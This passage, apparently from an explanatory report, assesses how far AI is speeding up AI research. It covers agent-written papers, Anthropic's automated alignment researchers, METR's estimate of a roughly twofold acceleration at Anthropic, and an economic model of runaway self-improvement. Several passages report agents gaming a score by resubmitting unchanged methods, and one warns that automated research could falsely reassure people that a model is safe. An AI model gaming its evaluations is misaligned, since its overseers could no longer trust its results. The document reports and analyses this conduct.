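- In the nanoGPT speedrun, AI gets credit for five contributions, which make up a fairly small share of the total progress. Progress did become more regular after September 2025, possibly because people were using AI without saying so.
- In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent. This isn't unusually large by the contest's own standards.
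- Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of a change. One recent edit credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6 percent faster.
- The other four cover text compression, two measures of progress on a common type of planning problem, and the theoretical limit on how fast anyone can multiply very large matrices. None of them credits AI with a record.

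METR finds this puzzling, because researchers have reported impressive results with AI on individual optimization problems. It suggests several explanations. People may have spent much more money on looking for security flaws than on looking for better algorithms. Compared with humans, AI may be better at finding security flaws than at finding algorithms. Some of the records may be too patchy to show a change. Or companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret.

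The measures also differ. Every new flaw adds to the count, so ten times as many searches could find nearly ten times as many flaws until they become scarce. A record improves only when an attempt beats every earlier one, and each improvement makes the next harder, so even a large increase in search effort might barely change the slope. If so, AI could still be useful for finding algorithms despite the flat records, but the records do suggest that better algorithms won't arrive as quickly as new security flaws.

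AI companies may also be keeping better training methods secret, because these methods are valuable and publishing them would help competitors. METR notes that Anthropic limits how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier models, so outsiders may be working with weaker tools than the company's own staff. A speedup from secret methods or stronger internal tools would show up only in a company's internal data. METR examined such data at Anthropic in 2026.

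## AI agents given whole research projects

AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and AIDE² each had to raise a score that a computer could calculate without human input. Much of AI research has no such score. Somebody has to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and work out whether a disappointing result was due to a bad idea or just a bad experiment. If AI can't do this well, people will have to keep doing it, and their pace will limit how fast AI can improve itself.

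One way to test AI on such work is to have it write papers and submit them to conferences. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper automatically. Three failed, and the fourth was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. But an acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half the papers the first accepts. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

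### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the researchers who wrote that paper to review the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

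They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas paper asks whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing its weights.
- The TabPFN paper looks for a way to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The detector has to work without knowing the right answers, and it should ignore changes that do no harm.

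For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model, and further credit for renting graphics processors. It could also use the internet and several AI tools that review drafts. The agent was built with OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies.

The agents did all of the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and typeset the finished papers. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

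They still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper got a 1.

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internals offer no advantage for detecting the problem. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every other attempt would fail. The agent also proposed a detector that doesn't use the model's internals, but Nguyen considered it a copy of existing methods.

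The Personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. It picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "formal", trained models on text typical of each trait, and mostly measured the trait by counting typical words. David Africa, the reviewer, said this may be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper about it has changed.

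The agents' AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults, and the one built into the scaffold never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to design better experiments or start again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, which suggests that they lacked judgment more than information or money. The reviews don't show that AI can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

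To check whether Claude or OpenClaw caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding scaffold. This agent found a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, whereas the Claude agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise the result was similar, with experiments that were too small and no new contribution. The agent also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for writing the paper. The team did not repeat the Personas project.

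### How much two papers can establish

Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, the median collaborator gave an agent a 30 percent chance of writing a paper that the original authors would at least weakly accept. If that estimate was correct and the two projects were independent, both would fail 49 percent of the time. Even agents that succeed on 78 percent of such projects would fail twice in a row about one time in twenty.

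The logs are more informative because they show how the agents failed. The agents made similar mistakes in all five runs, including two early trials and the run with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs covered only two questions, and other kinds of AI research may need less creativity.

The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Africa wrote in a side note that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a criticism an independent reviewer couldn't have made. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the published criticisms are specific, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections.

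Some features of the test may have made the agents look worse than they are. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. They also had only six days, while the original authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits its help with frontier AI research.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

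The same model did much better in an Anthropic project from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves differently from what its developers intend. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

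Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one repeated these steps:

1. It reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, and then proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so that it can't adjust the explanation afterwards.
3. Another model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.
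4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

*share closed = (new result − old result) ÷ (1 − old result)*

A method that raises a result from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares closed across benchmarks, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The team also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

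For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behavior on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven of the failures. The team then carried out the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

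Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. A researcher who saw an idea score zero would presumably have changed it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with some random error, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations of that error too high. The experiment shows that many attempts can beat one careful proposal, but not that the agents have better ideas than researchers do.

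### Why a measurable target helps

Both teams used Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain the different outcomes. The table lists what did differ.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Answer an open question | Raise a score |
| Feedback | Written reviews of drafts | A number after each short training run |
| Work in parallel | One main agent with helpers | Five agents sharing results |
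| Standard for success | Acceptance at a top conference | Better than the untrained model, or than untested human ideas |

The score probably matters most. Suppose only 2 percent of an agent's ideas are good, but a reliable score identifies them. In 150 attempts, the agent has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one good idea, even if it can't predict which ideas are promising. Without the score, it would still come up with about three good ideas, but it couldn't tell them from the other 147.

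Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This supports the explanation above, because an agent that can try that many methods and measure each one doesn't need a particularly good starting point. Both groups had read the same survey of human research, however, so this doesn't mean that human ideas were useless. The standard for success was also much lower than in the other experiment, which may account for part of the difference. Giving agents the same question with and without a score would be a better test.

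Even with a score, people still have to judge what to measure. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the gains did not generalize, so the project depended on people choosing several good benchmarks. Agents can also game a score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind.

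Mistakes may go unnoticed where no good test exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that the next model is safe when it isn't, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone.

How much agents' poor judgment slows AI progress depends on the source of that progress. If it comes mostly from thousands of small gains on well-defined measures, agents could still speed it up a lot. If it depends on a few new ideas that are expensive to test, they would help much less. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know which is closer to the truth.

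### OpenAI's "research intern"

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set this goal in October 2025, along with an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). Under this definition, people choose the tasks, so the announcement is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found.

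Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all day on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot.

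The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and found that agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, on tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which could be a quick clarification or a complete change of plan. The definition of an intern extends to tasks that take a few days. Agents probably need more help with those, since OpenAI says that they need more steering as tasks get more complex.

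OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 used a stricter measure, the share of all tasks that agents complete without help. From March to October, this share rose from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours. This is fast progress, although researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rate also varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

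Judgment still came mainly from people. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents struggled to plan experiments and that work that looked finished could need a lot of correction. OpenAI asked its staff who had come up with the key ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the key ideas. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed solutions jointly with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at telling which ideas were worth pursuing, but doubted that this would last.

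### What a full round without people would require

Using a scheme from Epoch AI, OpenAI sorts AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents now do a lot of the building and running. Very little of the text they produce is high-level planning, but this is weak evidence about who does the planning, since a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

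The closest these experiments come to a full round of self-improvement is a side project by Chen and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behavior of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the model trained on the best set scored 65 percent on an automated behavior test. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. However, people had chosen the failures to fix, the test and the starting model, and Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. Improving a model's behavior also doesn't make it better at research.

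A convincing demonstration would have to meet three conditions:

1. An AI system receives a company's code and data, a fixed amount of computing power, and no instruction more specific than to build a better successor.
2. It decides what to try, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach, and then trains the successor. People may keep the machines running or stop the work for safety reasons, but they don't suggest ideas, correct mistakes or choose between candidates.
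3. The successor is better than the original system at this same job, on research problems that neither has seen and with the same budget.

The developer would also have to report every attempt, because one success in fifty could be luck. A system could meet all three conditions and still be slower than human researchers, so it would complete a round of self-improvement without speeding anything up. OpenAI describes its goal as an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so the company could reach its March 2028 target without meeting the second condition.

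## METR's 2026 measurement of progress at Anthropic

AI can speed up AI development without doing a whole round of research by itself. If it saves researchers enough time, a company's models should start to improve faster, and the company's internal records should show this before public ones do. In 2026 METR examined such records at Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, and their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training compute,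 headcount, algorithmic efficiency, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

*acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before*

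If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, the acceleration is 1.9. This assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents about as much progress as a point further down.

METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have in two at the old rate. METR's overall judgment, which also draws on interviews and other internal data, is about 2, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

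The table compares these figures with others from METR and from Anthropic's system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about the abilities and risks of new models. Bot Mutiny reports the second and third figures, and the blogger thezvi reports the last two in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
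| METR, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |

The confidence interval accounts only for random error within one way of analyzing the data. Analyzing the data in different ways gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

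The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for why it is lower than 1.9. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so their scores may be a poor guide to Anthropic's rate of progress. The first explanation would mean 1.9 is too high, while the second would be a reason to give the 1.4 less weight.

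An intelligence explosion would require the rate of progress to keep rising, and these figures don't show that. A company that went from 10 points a year to 19 and stayed there would have sped up only once. METR did see signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it lists them among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

### Why faster growth in compute isn't the cause

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious explanation, did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress.

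Anthropic's training compute could explain the acceleration only if it began growing faster than before. Even rapid growth, such as tenfold every two years, would add about the same number of points each year before and after October 2025 if the growth rate stayed constant. METR had the company's training compute figures to check whether the growth rate had increased.

If growth in compute didn't speed up, the other sources of progress must have sped up by a larger factor than the total did. Suppose 5 of the original 10 points a year came from more compute and 5 from better methods and data. If the total rises to 19 and compute still contributes 5, methods and data now contribute 14, or 2.8 times as much as before. The real split could be quite different. METR estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and algorithms, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic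 progress.

The finding rules out only one explanation. A company can also hire more researchers, spend more compute on experiments, buy better data or happen to find an unusually good training method. Several of these may change in the same months as its use of AI. METR also had no otherwise identical company working without Claude to compare Anthropic with.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

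METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and calls this very uncertain. One way to read the figure is as a share of the added speed. If Anthropic now moves at 2 times the old rate, it has added one "old rate" of progress per year, and AI supplies 0.8 of that. Without this extra help from AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it

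*2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67*

times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the total acceleration is only 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.23, and if it is 3, it gives 2.14. All of these leave out whatever help AI was already providing before October 2025, because that help is part of the old rate.

The argument that AI caused a large share of the acceleration is mostly by elimination. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. For the pace of progress to double without faster growth in training compute, something else had to grow a great deal, and the use of AI clearly did. By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with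 AI doubling the pace.

The timing of the speedup complicates this argument. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. If one of those causes was a better training method, it might still be helping a year later, and AI's share would then be smaller than it looks. METR believes that AI's contribution has grown since. But as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) rightly stresses, METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause, so the doubling is better established than the 80 percent.

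Employees told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions could come soon.

### Few models, easy grading and a slow start

An estimate of the rate since October 2025 has to come from the few models Anthropic has trained since then, and some of the most important ones aren't public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR explained that the estimate in the Haiku 5.5 system card was lower than its own because it didn't include the newest models.

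These models matter because a one-time jump can look like a faster rate. Suppose a company's models usually gain 10 points a year, but one year a new model adds a one-time gain of 9. The 19-point total looks like nearly double the usual rate, but the next year's gain is 10 again. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and the rate otherwise didn't change. The scores of the unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. However, outsiders can't test those models, and three models from a few months is a small sample.

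The benchmarks have a similar weakness. The best models solve nearly every task in many of them, so the newest models' scores depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard enough.

METR's conclusion is also limited to "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that a program or a language model can grade these tasks, while "messy" ones are harder to define. The difference matters a lot for self-improvement because Claude Opus 4.8 did well when it had a score to raise but badly when it had to answer an open research question, and only the first ability is easy to measure with a benchmark. Developers can also train models directly on tasks that a computer can grade, so models may be improving unusually quickly at those tasks. However, METR notes that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models'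 real-world effects.

The old rate may be misleading too. Acceleration is the ratio of the new rate to the old one, so if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, an ordinary year would look fast. The old rate would have to be about 36 percent higher than measured to bring the acceleration down from 1.9 to the 1.4 that METR found for all developers. That is a big correction, but it isn't absurd for a company that released its first models in 2023 and had a lot of catching up to do afterwards.

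I think a modest acceleration is more likely than none, because most of METR's estimates are well above 1. But these problems make it hard to choose between 1.4 and 2.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that material. Its findings did depend on the redacted material.

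Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

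This is a reasonable argument for hiding the details of a training method, but a weaker one for hiding how much faster algorithms are improving, since competitors would learn much less from a single number. Still, knowing that a large gain is possible can encourage others to look for it.

The missing evidence might not settle the matter anyway. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. METR's team disagreed about the conclusions, but most came to believe the speed-up was about twofold. Readers therefore have to trust a divided team's judgment of ambiguous data, though that judgment is somewhat more credible because the team had not expected this result.

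METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome news of fast progress, but the same news could show that the company had crossed one of its own safety thresholds, so it isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred.

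Partway through the measurement, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. The only public figure is the company's own estimate, reported by Business Today, that about 6 percent of its compute for AI R&D went to safety work during one week in July 2026.

In October, under a separate agreement, Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six can publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design. This may make future assessments easier to check.

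### Why "12 times as productive" means so little

In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reports.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. It is very hard to know how long a task would have taken without AI, especially for someone who no longer works without it. AI also makes some tasks easy enough to be worth doing for the first time. A researcher might do much more work by producing ten extra charts in an afternoon, without learning much more.

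Amdahl's law shows how both 12 and 2 could be true. If employees do half of the work 12 times as fast, and the other half consists of waiting for training runs or for other people, the whole goes

*1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85*

times as fast. Nobody has shown that the right share is a half, so this doesn't confirm either number.

### Code share and the R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has published two other figures that people often treat as measures of speed. The first is that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

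Claude can write 80 percent of the code whether or not total output has grown. If engineers write as much code as before and Claude adds four times that amount, total output is five times as large. If Claude instead writes 80 percent of the code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves, output hasn't changed.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores quality. Research also depends on good ideas and training runs, and more code doesn't produce proportionally more good ideas or make a training run finish sooner.

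The second figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research work into six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. The share of work at AL4, where Claude "leads", rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

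This is a better guide to automation than the code share, because it covers research as well as programming. It still doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go at most

*1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35*

times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could also be smaller, because people have to supervise what Claude leads, and an agent may spend days on something a person would have dropped after an hour.

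The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent probably exaggerates how abruptly Claude's role changed. If Claude needed five corrections on a typical task in February and only one in August, a lot of work could move from the level below into AL4 within a few months, even though Claude improved gradually. Claude models also assigned the ratings, and Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work.

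Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly nearly automate it by the end of that year. A trend over a few months is a fragile basis for this projection. The first tasks Claude took over were presumably the easiest to hand over, so the last 26 percent may take much longer than the first.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

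Whether the speed-up is slightly below or above 2 matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, contains an early-warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI R&D, and the company has discussed its own progress in terms of a factor of two.

In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

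Anthropic wrote in its public risk report for August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

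Calling 1.97 "not yet a factor of 2" is accurate, but makes it sound further from 2 than it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

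The system cards that followed gave estimates of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5, in September, and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Both are consistent with METR's later figure, because the first is only a minimum and the second leaves out the newest models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further than the review. After reading their report and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

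McCandlish didn't say in his November 5 statement whether he agreed with her about the threshold. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

A threshold of 2 is difficult to apply when the best estimate has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic waits until it is sure that the figure is above 2, it will probably act late, because it can measure a change in the rate of progress only after training several models at the new rate. If it acts as soon as 2 is plausible, it should arguably have acted in August. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, which is meant to allow preparation before the danger is certain.

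### Bottlenecks over the next 12 months

METR also looked for significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

Some news reports shortened this to a finding of no bottlenecks, which is a stronger claim. METR says its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view. If a few more weeks of data could change METR's view again, the absence of known bottlenecks is only moderate evidence that none exist. Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis too, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR came close to accepting.

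The four areas also leave out human judgment and review. Anthropic said in June that human review had become a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, and agents still need people to choose research questions and notice bad experiments. These limits could keep the speed-up near 2 even as the models improve, because human work would take up a growing share of each project's time.

Even without such a limit, a twofold speed-up would not be enough to show that the process can sustain itself, because that also depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

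## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

Whether AI research can keep accelerating without outside help depends on how large each speed-up is compared with the one before. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including two METR researchers, published a model of this feedback in September 2026 and made a first attempt to put numbers into it.

### The model

The model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train an AI system of a given ability. If a training run that took 300 chips last year takes 100 this year, with the same result and in the same time, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

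Economists describe how quickly improvements get harder to find with an elasticity. Here, it is the percentage change in how much efficiency a fixed number of researchers add per year when the current level of efficiency rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes. If this elasticity is 0.5, doubling efficiency makes the yearly addition only 1.41 times as large, so the growth rate falls by 29 percent. Economists have found elasticities well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which fits the ever larger research effort behind Moore's law.

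AI adds another route. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Research effort here includes human researchers, AI systems that do research, and the compute they use for experiments. With outside inputs such as staff and chips held fixed, progress accelerates if

*d + r × e × c > 1*

where each letter is an elasticity:

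- *d* is the effect of current efficiency on the rate of new improvements
- *r* is the effect of research effort on that rate
- *e* is the effect of AI capability on research effort
- *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability

As long as *d* is below one, the same condition can be written as a product of three terms:

*[r ÷ (1 − d)] × e × c > 1*

The product on the left is the loop gain, or how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes in one pass around the loop. The term in brackets is the return to R&D, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1 percent and stays there, so it already accounts for diminishing returns.

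The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took a year and outside inputs didn't grow. "Total elasticity" is the left-hand side of the earlier formula, *d + r × e × c*.

| Loop gain | Total elasticity in the example | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … |
| Exactly one | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … |
| Above one | 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … |

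With a loop gain below one, progress slows but never stops. At exactly one, growth is exponential, though any small change would tip it toward slowdown or acceleration. Above one, the acceleration sustains itself. All the doublings in the last row would fit into about 41 months, the same pattern as Chalmers's speed explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, which becomes infinite in finite time. However, they don't expect the elasticities to stay constant, so a loop gain that is above one today may not still be above one next year.

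### Why one ECI point would have to add 15 percent

To estimate the return to R&D, Cunningham and colleagues compare two growth rates. By a 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. Research inputs grew at about the same pace, with staff at leading AI companies growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If efficiency triples each time research effort triples, the return to R&D is

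*ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1*

The estimate measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Because the scale has no natural zero, each extra point is treated as the same proportional gain in capability. Models trained with three times as much compute score about 7 points higher, and the estimate assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. This makes the response of capability to efficiency about 6.5, so a 1 percent improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

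Nobody has properly measured the remaining term, the response of research effort to capability. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how large it would have to be:

*1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15*

Progress would sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

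They then make a rough estimate of the actual figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers faster at all, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity went from no gain to fourfold over 16 points, each point added

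*4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent*

Nine percent is below the threshold of 15, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They don't state the loop gain, but it follows from their figures:

*1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59*

### Why a doubled pace can come from a loop gain below one

A loop gain of 0.59 is still a lot of feedback. If researchers make algorithms 1 percent more efficient, better AI eventually adds another 0.59 percent, that improvement adds about 0.35 percent, and so on. The total is

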